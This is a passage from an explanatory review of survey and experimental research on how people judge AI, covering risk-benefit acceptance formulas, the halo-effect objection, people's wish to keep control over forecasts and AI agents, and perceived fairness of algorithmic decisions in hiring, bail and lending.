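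A direct test would have the same people answer both sets of questions about the same uses of AI. Until someone runs one, the American result is better evidence on whether moral concerns matter, because the German study did not measure them separately.

### Predicting the public and predicting a person

Both formulas fit averages, which are easier to predict than individual opinions. The procedure in *Micro scenarios for technology analysis* (Brauner, 2025) converts a table with one row per participant into one with one row per topic, which removes the disagreement between participants.

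We can estimate how much disappears in this way. The overall ratings in the German survey had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of 57.8 percentage points. The 71 averages have a standard deviation of only about 21.4. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so differences between scenarios make up roughly this share of the variance in single ratings:

(21.4 ÷ 57.8)² ≈ 14%

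The formula explains 96.5% of this 14%. The other 86% comes from differences between people, differences in how one person reacts to different scenarios, and chance. A person's own ratings of risk and benefit may explain much of this 86% too. People who saw more benefit in the scenarios they read also rated them better overall, with a correlation of 0.87. But this correlation is also based on averages, taken over each person's 15 scenarios.

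Eriksson and colleagues tested their formula on individual ratings. For each of about 7,000 ratings, they used the same person's 11 other ratings to estimate how lenient that person was and how much weight that person gave each of the five qualities. They combined these weights with what other participants had said about the application. For example, a woman who rated every dishonest use harshly would be expected to object to an AI-enhanced dating profile too, because most other people call it dishonest.

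The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.51, so the formula accounts for about 26% of the variance in single ratings, far less than the 91.4% for averages. It still did better than a simpler prediction based only on the person's general leniency, which had a correlation of 0.30 and accounted for 9% of the variance. The formula also did not use the person's own opinion of the application's qualities, which their verdict might have influenced.

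Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people disagree partly because they weigh the same qualities differently. Their comparison does not establish this, because the simpler prediction left out which application the person was judging. Some or all of the full prediction's improvement could come from including the application, since nearly everyone dislikes robot surgeons and likes automatic grocery orders. To isolate the effect of personal weights, we would need to compare the full prediction with one that gives everyone the same weights.

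### The halo objection

A halo effect could produce the same pattern in both studies. Someone who finds the idea of a robot judge repellent may call it risky, useless, dishonest and unnatural for that reason alone, and the ratings would then closely match the verdict.

The objection has some independent support. Across two studies of four AI applications, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a single underlying factor best explained people's attitudes. Researchers infer such a factor, or common cause, when answers to different questions rise and fall together. The paper interprets the result as a sign that moral intuitions come first and guide later reasoning. We would also expect a single factor if some people simply trust technology companies less than others do, so the result is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it.

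The German study is more exposed to a halo effect than the American one. Participants gave five ratings for each of 15 scenarios, and the median time for the whole survey was 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating even if they spent no time on the other questions. In the Australian experiment by Finucane and colleagues, a time limit of 5.2 seconds strengthened the inverse relation between risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments. They also cite evidence that survey answers partly reflect which words tend to occur together, so the word "criminals" may lead to a high risk rating regardless of what AI does in the scenario.

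The participants did not simply mark the same end of every scale, though. Their ratings of likelihood were almost unrelated to their overall verdicts, so they must have considered at least that question separately. They also rated valuable AI art as fairly safe but thoroughly useless, which a single feeling would not produce. Still, we cannot tell from these ratings how much of the link between risk, benefit and the verdict comes from a halo effect.

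Eriksson and colleagues tried to answer the objection with several checks, starting with how strongly the five qualities were correlated. If one feeling influenced all the answers, uses that people dislike should score badly on every quality. But the average correlation between two qualities, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, was only 0.26. People also apparently had different reasons for similar verdicts. The driverless car and the improved dating profile were about equally acceptable (3.43 and 3.23), but 94% called the car risky and 3% called it dishonest, while 19% called the dating profile risky and 84% called it dishonest.

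The researchers then compared how people who accepted each application and people who rejected it rated its qualities. Across applications, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.69 for risk, 0.66 for reduced accountability, and 0.59 for both dishonesty and unnaturalness. For example, people who accept AI-operated weapons tend to agree with opponents that these are riskier than AI-written emails. This agreement would be hard to explain if calling an application risky were only a way of rejecting it.

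Supporters' and opponents' ratings of benefit had a correlation of only 0.31, much lower than for the other ratings, so benefit ratings may depend more on a person's attitude than the others do. The correlation might also be low because opponents see so little benefit in any use that their ratings vary little. Either way, this is a particular problem for the German formula, in which benefit is the strongest predictor and risk is the only other one.

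The most demanding check removes the effect of there being more opponents of some applications than of others. Suppose that 80% of people oppose AI nurses and 20% oppose AI tutors, and that in both cases 90% of opponents and 30% of supporters call the application risky. The overall share who call it risky is then:

AI nurses: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 78%

AI tutors: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 42%

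AI nurses seem much riskier only because more of the people rating them are opponents. Eriksson and colleagues therefore calculated the figure separately for opponents and supporters, then averaged the two. In this example, the average is (90% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 60% for both applications, so the apparent difference in risk disappears.

With the qualities measured in this way, the formula still predicted 46.6% of the variance in acceptability. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that its true predictive power lies between 46.6% and 91.4%. The lower figure comes from a test designed to remove the halo effect and is still about half the original, so the five qualities are unlikely to be only excuses for a verdict people had already reached.

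The lower figure may be an underestimate. If a use becomes unpopular because more people come to see it as risky, the correction removes some of that real effect along with the halo effect. The correction also makes the measures less reliable, because supporters' answers count for half of the average even when there are few supporters. Each application had only about 70 ratings, and something as unpopular as AI-controlled nuclear weapons must have had few supporters among them.

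But it could also be too high, because the correction treats all opponents alike, although some were far more hostile than others. The correction also can't remove a feeling that supporters and opponents share. Someone who thinks people should be free to have a relationship with a robot may still find the idea creepy, and call it unnatural for that reason. Having one group rate the qualities and another rate the acceptability would not solve this, because both groups would have the same feeling. The range from 46.6% to 91.4% is therefore a reasonable guide, but the true figure could fall outside it.

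### What a change in perceptions would do

Even without a halo effect, neither formula would show what causes acceptance. Both studies measured opinions at a single time, and neither changed people's perception of an application to see whether their verdict changed too. The coefficients are based on comparisons between different uses of AI, in which uses that seem more dishonest are also less acceptable. A campaign to make one particular use seem honest might have a larger effect than the coefficients imply, a smaller one or none.

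Uses of AI that differ in one quality usually differ in many others. AI sentencing seems less natural than AI fraud detection, but it also affects a person's freedom, takes over a public office and reminds people of particular news stories. In a regression with five measures, the estimated effect of unnaturalness may therefore include the effect of something left out. The breakdown of the gap between email and sentencing has the same weakness. It describes how the ratings differ, so the two points that remain after accounting for risk and benefit are only an estimate of the gap that would be left if AI sentencing became safe and useful.

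Philipp Brauner nevertheless suggested, based on the German result, that developers and policymakers who want more acceptance may achieve more by pointing out tangible benefits than by trying to reduce risks (interview in Dolan, 2025, *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*). He called this finding controversial, given real dangers such as data breaches. The coefficients of 0.672 and −0.490 do not support the advice. They would favour benefits only if a campaign could raise perceived benefit by as much as a safety measure lowers perceived risk, and the survey has no data on either.

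Lowering the perceived risk of a technology can also raise its perceived benefit, as a text on nuclear safety did in an experiment by Finucane and colleagues. If the same is true of AI, a hospital that makes its diagnostic system safer may also make it seem more beneficial, and the formula's risk coefficient alone would understate the value of the improvement.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that developers could address specific moral concerns, for example by making clear who is accountable for a decision. The survey also doesn't show whether this would make people more accepting of an application. A vignette experiment about an AI hiring system could test it fairly easily by telling only half of the participants that a named manager must answer for each decision. The survey can't settle why people with experience of an application find it more acceptable either, since they may have tried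 it because they already approved of it.

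## Threats to autonomy and human control

Experiments show that autonomy affects what people accept, although it is not among the five concerns in Eriksson and colleagues' formula. Many more people choose to use a computer's forecasts when they have even a small say over them. Surveys are harder to interpret, because "losing control" can mean very different things.

### Three worries about control

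People who tell a survey that they worry about losing control to AI may have different things in mind. A driver may think of a car that overrides the steering, a warehouse worker may think of a camera that times every task, and a science fiction reader may think of a machine that nobody can switch off. A manual override would reassure the driver but not the other two.

To measure the loss of personal choice, researchers need to ask both who should do a task and who should make the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examines attitudes to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Participants distinguished between how much of a task the AI should do, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and where humans should keep authority. They were open to AI doing much of the work but wanted to oversee it, approve it or make the final decision.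 A single scale from "the human does everything" to "the AI does everything" would not capture this combination.

Questions about privacy measure how much people worry about being watched, but don't show whether they also worry about being steered. A shopping site may use only data that a customer is happy to share and still push the customer towards certain products. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) comes closer to measuring concern about steering. It covers system prompts, the standing instructions, usually written by companies, that tell a chatbot how to behave. In the study, 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over these prompts.

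Measuring the fear that humanity will lose control of AI requires a different question, such as whether people will still be able to correct or shut down very capable systems. Majorities in polls want AI kept under human control, but the driver and the warehouse worker could agree with that without having this fear. Eriksson and colleagues found a willingness to shut down a seemingly conscious AI, but that does not measure the fear either, because it concerns whether people have the right to control AI rather than whether they will be able to.

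These worries may also differ in how they affect acceptance. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, and people who expected to save money wanted more. Privacy concern did not predict how much automation people wanted after controlling for other factors, including trust in the AI. Privacy may still matter, however, if people who worry about it trust AI less.

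### Letting people adjust a forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they can change its forecasts. The researchers had earlier found that most people will use such a model until they see it make mistakes. After that, many prefer a human's forecasts, even when these are worse, which the researchers called algorithm aversion.

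In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how well 20 real high school students had done on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They answered in percentiles, where a student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of students. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5.

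Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose them over their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed to be willing to use the model. When they couldn't change its forecasts, 47% chose it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, and an adjustment of 2 can correct little of that, so the result isn't easily explained by a realistic hope of fixing the model's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control rather than as much as possible, though they did not test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10.

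One explanation is reactance, the resentment people feel when they lose a choice, which makes them want it back. The third experiment provides some evidence for this. Half of the 818 participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for the first ten students, while the others could adjust them. Those who couldn't adjust the forecasts were less satisfied with the process. After seeing how accurate their first forecasts had been, participants chose a method for the next ten. Only 12% of those who had to use the unchanged model chose to do so again, compared with 30% of those who could adjust it.

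But the participants who had to use the model never made their own forecasts, so they didn't find out how inaccurate those forecasts would have been. That may be why fewer of them chose the model. The experiment also measured satisfaction and choices rather than resentment, so its results are consistent with reactance but don't establish it.

People also want control when they rely on another person rather than a machine. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants forecasts from another person instead of a model. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and use of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%. Some apparent aversion to AI may therefore be a reluctance to hand a decision over completely to anyone.

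Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people charts of the model's logic made little difference (63.9% chose it with the charts and 60.2% without), though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The adjustment limit was also fairly generous, since the model's average error was 80 bicycles, so the study confirms that control increases use but not that a tiny amount is enough.

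### AI that advises and AI that acts

These experiments used statistical models, which only produce a number. Current AI systems can also negotiate, make bookings and buy things, so people may feel uneasy about them acting on their own.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested three ways of working with the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game, the AI was an advisor and suggested trades that players could accept, change or ignore. In another, it was a coach and commented on the trades they came up with. In the third, it was a delegate and traded for them. On each turn, players could also choose not to use the AI.

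Of the participants, 44% liked the advisor best and only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more value than the participants' own, but participants with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored its advice.

People therefore also prefer control when they use a language model, but control affects their performance differently. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could adjust the forecasts did better because more of them used a model they would otherwise have rejected. In the bargaining games, people used their control to replace good proposals with worse ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI acts by itself but lets the user veto each action. Their experiment did not test this, so it is still unclear whether a very small amount of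 control would make people as willing to use a language model as it did with a forecasting model.

The result also doesn't prove that the delegate made people uneasy, since they may simply have enjoyed bargaining. But it is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that people accept AI less when it carries out decisions than when it gives advice. The 116 participants in the *Controllable Complementarity* experiment (2025) also strongly preferred an AI partner whose behaviour they could set. They found it more predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with than one whose settings they could not see.

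Few people want to keep complete control over AI or give it up entirely. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a survey of 64 students, most of them in computer science, about AI systems that act across files and websites. Of these students, 42% preferred to share control, and 33% preferred to do most of the work themselves with occasional help. Only 6% wanted to delegate everything, and 5% wanted to do everything by hand. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, some participants said that unrestricted control over a chatbot's instructions would be too much for them, and one did not want to "act as a developer for the AI".

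### Moral decisions and settled rules

People sometimes object to a machine making a decision even when the decision would not have been theirs to make. In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the outcome is good. They traced this partly to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

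Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked whether the aversion to AI making moral decisions extends to AI that only checks whether people follow a moral rule. An AI in this role might look for suppliers that break a rule against forced labour. People still make the moral choice, because they wrote the rule.

In one experiment, 302 US residents read about a clothing company that could make more money by being lax about how its suppliers treated workers. Half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while the rest read that it had no such standards and needed someone to set them. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, with higher numbers favouring the AI.

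The average was 34.5 for deciding on the rules and 46.9 for applying them. People clearly favoured the human for the moral decision but had no clear preference for the routine checking, since 46.9 is not reliably different from the midpoint of 50. They also disagreed widely. When asked for their reasons, 52% of those who read about deciding on the rules said in some form that moral questions need a human, compared with 33% of those who read about applying them.

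Nyilasy and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in a study of 299 people who judged a bank that used either an AI or a human to check compliance. The bank scored 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the human. Participants also suspected the AI less of having ulterior motives (3.02, compared with 4.36 for the human). But they had read that the bank paid its executives according to profit, which gave them a reason to distrust a human in the role. The AI's advantage might be smaller compared with an independent human inspector.

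Another experiment tried to test whether suspicion of human motives explains the preference. The researchers told some participants that the AI or the human had previously put profit before ethics. If suspicion explained the preference, this warning should have removed the AI's advantage, but the advantage stayed almost the same (0.30 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.32 without the warning). However, participants still thought that the human had worse motives than the AI, so the result neither confirms the explanation nor rules it out.

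The distinction between deciding and checking may help explain why people object to some legal uses of AI more than others. Issuing a fixed fine for speeding mostly means applying a rule. Sentencing often requires a judge to weigh a defendant's remorse, circumstances and chances of reform, which is much closer to the moral decisions people want to keep for humans.

### The work people want to keep

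Workers who hand a task over to AI can lose a way of showing that they are good at their job. A translator who now corrects machine translations may work faster but feel that the skill that earned her respect no longer counts. If so, she may reject a useful program because it threatens her sense of competence and her professional identity.

However, some workers are glad to lose a task. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) collected 620 ratings of 171 computer-based tasks from 202 US workers who knew the tasks well. Workers rated how pointless each task felt, for example whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it. They also said how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it.

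The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted to automate it. A one standard deviation increase in pointlessness went with a 0.39-point increase, on a five-point scale, in the wish to automate. The tasks that felt least pointless, which workers were also least keen to give up, often involved making decisions, having a concrete effect or coordinating other people, such as planning a fundraising event. Tasks can differ in this way within one job. A nurse found it highly purposeful to order and interpret diagnostic tests, but less meaningful to record patients' vital signs.

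The survey does not show that a sense of agency makes people want to keep a task. Workers also thought that pointless tasks needed less human involvement, so they may have wanted to automate them partly because they expected AI to do them well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* provides more direct evidence that fulfilment matters, but this evidence is also correlational. Researchers could test the effect of agency by giving people more or less freedom in the same task and then offering to automate it.

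AI may more easily take over tasks that give workers freedom. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up with tasks less exposed to AI. The more exposed tasks scored 0.115 points higher on a five-point scale for freedom in how to do them, 0.127 higher for making workers happy and 0.293 higher for creativity. These differences are small and come from a language model's estimates of how workers would rate thousands of tasks. Actual workers' ratings of 171 tasks showed a similar pattern for freedom and happiness, but not for creativity.

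Ranjit and colleagues also asked workers whether giving up a task might reduce their influence or make others question their role. They compared the answers with the task's exposure to AI, but not with whether the worker wanted to automate it. The results therefore don't show whether people reject AI because they fear losing standing, which would be the clearest sign of a threat to identity.

A worker's wish to automate a task can also conflict with the interests of the people it affects. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that workers tended to find pointless, but an applicant may see it as an important decision that deserves a person's attention.

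### Giving up control for convenience

People who say they value control often give it up to save effort. Gillespie and colleagues found, for example, that many employees rely on AI output without checking it. An experiment described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) let people hand their decisions to an AI in games played with others for money. They did so about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player would not find out. Handing over the decision saved them the effort of justifying it and may have made them feel less responsible for a selfish choice.

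How much people care about the choice also matters. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes people's views on an AI agent that could manage their household energy. One participant, who found energy tariffs baffling, said, "I would be quite happy to let AI go ahead and find the best". But all the participants initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence once they trusted it. They were more doubtful if an energy supplier provided the agent, since it might then serve the supplier's interests.

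People may gladly give up the work of choosing but may still value the right to say no, even if they don't use it much. In the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust a model's forecasts used only about half to two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. Similarly, an energy customer might approve every tariff an AI agent suggests but still object if the agent stopped asking.

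The energy customer can also stop using the agent at any time. How easily people delegate to an assistant is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept AI that others impose on them, such as a system that turns down welfare claims.

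## Threats to fairness

Job applicants and welfare claimants usually cannot opt out of a system that judges them, so they depend on it to be fair. But people mean several things by a fair decision, and a system can satisfy one meaning while violating another. Many people think an algorithm less biased than a manager, yet consider the manager's decision fairer. ("Algorithm", in this research, means any computer program that reaches decisions by rules or statistics, including AI.)

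### Outcome, procedure and the individual case

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, all equally able to do the job, and its hiring program invites 20 of each to an interview. The outcome is fair between men and women. Researchers call this kind of fairness distributive justice because it concerns who gets what.

Procedural justice concerns how an organisation reaches its decisions. According to *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020), people consider a procedure fairer when it is consistent, uses accurate information and is free of personal bias. The hiring program is consistent and may have no bias against women, but it might rely on poor information. For example, it might favour applicants who repeat words from the job advertisement, which is a bad guide to how well they would work.

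A hiring program can also treat an individual unfairly. One applicant explains in her covering letter that she spent two years nursing her father, but the program ignores the letter and deducts points for the gap in her employment. A manager who read the letter might use their discretion to invite her to an interview, but might also use it to favour an old friend's son.

### Algorithms as managers

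Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, expected people to find algorithms fairer than managers at hiring, because hiring leaves a lot of room for human bias. In an online experiment in 2016, 228 people in the United States each read about one of four decisions that either a manager or an algorithm had made about a worker. Two of the tasks were mechanical (assigning maintenance work in a factory and calling in café staff at busy times), and two seemed to need human skills (choosing job applicants for interview and rating call-centre staff from recordings of their calls). Participants rated how fair the decision was to the worker, from 1 to 7.

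| Decision | Fairness with a manager | Fairness with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in café staff | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Rating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 |

For the mechanical tasks, the differences in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions were small enough to be due to chance. For hiring and staff ratings, people found the algorithm much less fair than a human, the opposite of what Lee had expected. People gave the café decision low fairness ratings whether a human or an algorithm made it, mainly because the worker got only a few hours' notice.

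When explaining their ratings, participants tended to say the manager was fair because such decisions were part of a manager's job. Those who thought the algorithm was fair often mentioned its lack of bias. But about half of those who read about the hiring algorithm called it unfair, and many expected it to search for keywords or miss qualities that are hard to measure. One person thought the café algorithm was "probably more impartial than a person would be", but worried that it would not notice if a worker was under stress.

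Some of these complaints are about how well algorithms perform. In a pilot survey, 21 people had mostly expected managers to be better than algorithms at hiring and at rating staff. It is unfair to lose a bonus because a program mistook a joke for rudeness. Where ability is the problem, the gap should narrow as AI gets better at understanding conversation, and Lee expected people's idea of a "human" task to change over time. Other participants found it demeaning for a machine to judge a person at all, and Lee thought this might not change however well the machine performed. The experiment can't separate the two complaints. It also had only about 30 people in each group, and they judged a stranger's situation rather than their own.

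### Being reduced to a number

Newman and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether people find algorithms unfair because they expect them to overlook whatever is hard to quantify. In one, 199 US participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either its managers or an algorithm had chosen which workers. On average, participants rated the fairness of the decision 4.92 out of 7 when managers made it and 4.21 when the algorithm did, a difference of half a standard deviation. The gap was about the same for promotions as for layoffs, so anger at bad news does not explain it.

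Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 compared with 6.0 on average). They thought it paid as much attention as the managers did to things like hours worked, but less to leadership, attitude and potential. Collecting more data on employees may therefore do little to make an algorithm seem fair if people think it is the wrong kind of data.

In another experiment, 197 students imagined having their performance reviewed by a manager or an algorithm, based on sales figures, customer surveys and a video in which employees explained their year. Students agreed more strongly that the algorithm would reduce them to a number and lose information about them (4.80, compared with 4.03 for the manager), and they rated it less fair (3.87 compared with 4.35). In a statistical model, students who felt reduced to a number also expected the review to take their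 results out of context, and those who expected this found the review less fair. But this could be a halo effect, since students who disliked the algorithm for some other reason might have agreed with all these criticisms.

An experiment with 1,654 employees of a large private university provides better evidence that numbers matter in themselves. The employees read about a new process for deciding on raises, promotions and layoffs, run by either a human resources team or an algorithm. The process considered either numerical factors, such as hours worked, or qualities such as leadership skills. Emphasising numbers lowered fairness ratings from 3.58 to 3.30, while using an algorithm lowered them from 3.52 to 3.35. The objection to numbers therefore applies to human managers too. Both effects were small. For the algorithm, *d* was 0.11, which means that if one employee were picked at random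 from each group, the one who read about the team would give the higher fairness rating only about 53% of the time.

Giving a human a role in an algorithm's decision does not necessarily make it seem fairer. Newman and colleagues described four ways of setting bonuses to 189 people. An algorithm whose figures the human resources team could adjust by up to 10% seemed about as unfair as an algorithm alone, while a team that could consult an algorithm seemed about as fair as a team alone. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts themselves, within similar limits. A manager who can adjust an algorithm's decisions may therefore feel in control while employees still think the algorithm is making them.

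In the last of the five experiments, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Telling them what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas and tone of voice, made a human evaluator seem fairer but did not make an algorithm seem fairer. Without these details, the two seemed about equally fair. Overall, the algorithm had no clear disadvantage in this experiment, the only one in which people expected to be judged themselves. The fairness penalty for algorithms in the other four may partly reflect how people think about algorithms in the abstract.

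In a 2022 systematic review, Christopher Starke and colleagues examined 58 empirical studies of how fair people think algorithms are. They found that researchers defined and measured fairness in very different ways and worked almost entirely in Western democracies. Research on AI attitudes in general has a similar geographical imbalance. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 28% covered the United States, 8% China and 6% India. The differences in how researchers define fairness help explain why another group of studies seems to contradict Lee and Newman.

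### When people expect human prejudice

The managers in Lee's and Newman's scenarios gave no sign of prejudice, and people who have reason to expect it may see the choice between a human and an algorithm differently. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) found in seven studies that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans, because they see algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. People were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination.

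Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that both the general population and stigmatised groups think algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally. Black and low-income patients are more likely than others to die of many diseases, and *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, by Bigman, Yam and colleagues, found that the prospect of such inequality makes people more favourable to algorithms in medicine. But belonging to a disadvantaged group does not by itself produce this preference. In the first four of Newman's experiments, women and ethnic minorities penalised the algorithm about as much as other participants did.

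Whether people favor algorithms or humans also depends on the setting. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 US adults which of the two performs better in the real world. They defined fairness as making wrong decisions equally often about white and minority people. For decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial, 33% thought algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, while 40% thought the same of judges. For bank loans, 38% preferred algorithms on both counts and 30% preferred bank managers. Most of the remaining respondents chose a human on one count and an algorithm on the other.

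*For Me or Against Me?* found that people thought an unfavourable decision was fairer, and reacted less negatively to it, when it came from an AI rather than a human. An applicant may find it easier to accept a rejection that does not seem personal.

These results are compatible with Lee's and Newman's, since freedom from bias is only one part of a fair procedure. A woman who expects a sexist interviewer may choose the algorithm even though she knows it will miss things about her, while an applicant without that fear may care more about what it will miss. Neither choice is evidence of how biased the algorithm actually is, and people who assume it is impartial may accept a system that discriminates against them.

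### Less anger at a biased algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, even though a single program can reject thousands of applicants. Their eight studies concerned hiring that discriminated against women, and some of the scenarios drew on Amazon's résumé-screening tool. Participants included US online samples, a British sample chosen to resemble the population, and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

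The researchers trace the difference to perceived motive. When a recruiter keeps turning down qualified women, people suspect sexism. They are less likely to attribute prejudice to a program because they don't think it has feelings about women. Even Norwegian employees who reported knowing more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by a recruiter. Participants were angrier, however, when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm, because they could then blame people with a motive.

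Using an algorithm gives employers some protection when discrimination occurs. Participants were less likely to hold a company responsible or find it legally liable if the discrimination came from an algorithm rather than an employee. But a company also got less credit when its algorithm reduced gender inequality than when its employees did.

However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies in which participants (1,252 in total) attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. More recent work suggests that reactions depend on how human the algorithm's reasoning seems. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) used one set of existing data and four experiments to show that members of groups protected by discrimination law respond more negatively when an algorithm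 seems to sort people into social categories as humans do. People may therefore judge a screening program more harshly if it seems to reason that "she is a woman, so she will leave to have children" than if it seems only to calculate. If so, AI that explains its decisions in fluent sentences could provoke more anger than older programs did, though none of these studies tested that directly.

Bigman's results suggest that discrimination may cause less resistance to AI than news coverage implies. But Bigman studied outrage, which is a response to a wrong that has already happened, whereas Lee and Newman asked whether an arrangement is fair in the first place. A job applicant may object to an algorithm judging her and still be angrier with a recruiter who rejects her for being a woman than with an algorithm that does the same. Low outrage also doesn't mean approval. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found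 that believing algorithms are impartial makes people less willing to act against possible discrimination, so a biased system may meet little protest because few people suspect it.

### Why equal outcomes can cost accuracy

So far, people have judged fairness by itself, but in practice, making outcomes more equal between groups may mean making more mistakes overall or treating similar people differently. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank with 20 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. The bank's program estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone above 55%. Among those who would repay, it approves 60% of the disadvantaged group and 83% of the other applicants.

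If the bank lowered the threshold to 30% for everyone, the approval rate for reliable applicants in the disadvantaged group would rise to 80%, but correct decisions would fall from 14 out of 20 to 11. If it lowered the threshold only for the disadvantaged group, it would get 13 right. But then two people with the same estimated chance of repaying could get different decisions, which many would consider an unfair procedure.

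### Bail, loans and the identity of the judge

Bansak and Paulson measured how people make such trade-offs with a conjoint experiment. In 2022, each of their 9,030 participants compared ten pairs of decision-makers, for either bail or bank loans. Each pair had two humans, two algorithms or one of each. Each decision-maker was described by three randomly chosen percentages. For bail, these were the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. For loans, they were the default rate and the corresponding shares of wrongly refused applicants. Bansak and Paulson measured unfairness as the gap between the white and minority figures.

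In the bail version, each percentage ranged from 10 to 50. Each one-point increase in the crime rate lowered the chance that participants would choose a decision-maker by 1.1 percentage points, so the highest crime rate lowered it by about 40 × 1.1 = 44 points compared with the lowest. The table shows the same calculation for the other measures and for loans, where the percentages ranged from 0 to 10. The last row comes from choices between one human and one algorithm.

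| Change in the decision-maker | Effect on being chosen, bail (points) | Effect on being chosen, loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate, best to worst | −44 | −43 |
| Wrong decisions about minority people, best to worst | −32 | −36 |
| Wrong decisions about white people, best to worst | −24 | −26 |
| Gap between the two groups, none to largest | −8 | −8 |
| Algorithm instead of human | −8 | −4 |

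Performance mattered far more than whether the decision-maker was human. An algorithm needed a crime rate about 8 points lower to be chosen as often as a judge with otherwise identical figures. Even eliminating the gap between groups would not have been enough. Participants gave that gap about the same weight for humans and algorithms, so there is no sign that they hold algorithms to a stricter standard of equality.

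Participants may still have cared about fairness, even though the gap between groups had only a small effect. For example, one judge might wrongly jail 30% of low-risk defendants in both groups, while another wrongly jails 30% of low-risk minority defendants but only 20% of low-risk white ones. The second judge treats the groups less equally but wrongly jails fewer people, and no minority defendant is worse off. Participants' choices imply a preference for the second judge, because the lower error rate for white defendants adds 10 × 0.6 = 6 points and the gap subtracts 10 × 0.2 = 2. They seem to have cared more about preventing wrongful decisions than about distributing them equally. They also gave more weight to wrong decisions about minority people than about white people, which may itself reflect a concern for fairness.

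When asked directly, people gave equality a higher priority than they did in the experiment. For bail, 26% ranked equal error rates as the most important goal, 20% chose low error rates and 54% chose low crime. Some may have wanted to give a respectable answer. Others may have overlooked the gap in error rates during the experiment, because the profiles didn't display it and participants had to work it out by subtraction. But people who had a degree or took longer over the survey gave the gap no more weight than others did.

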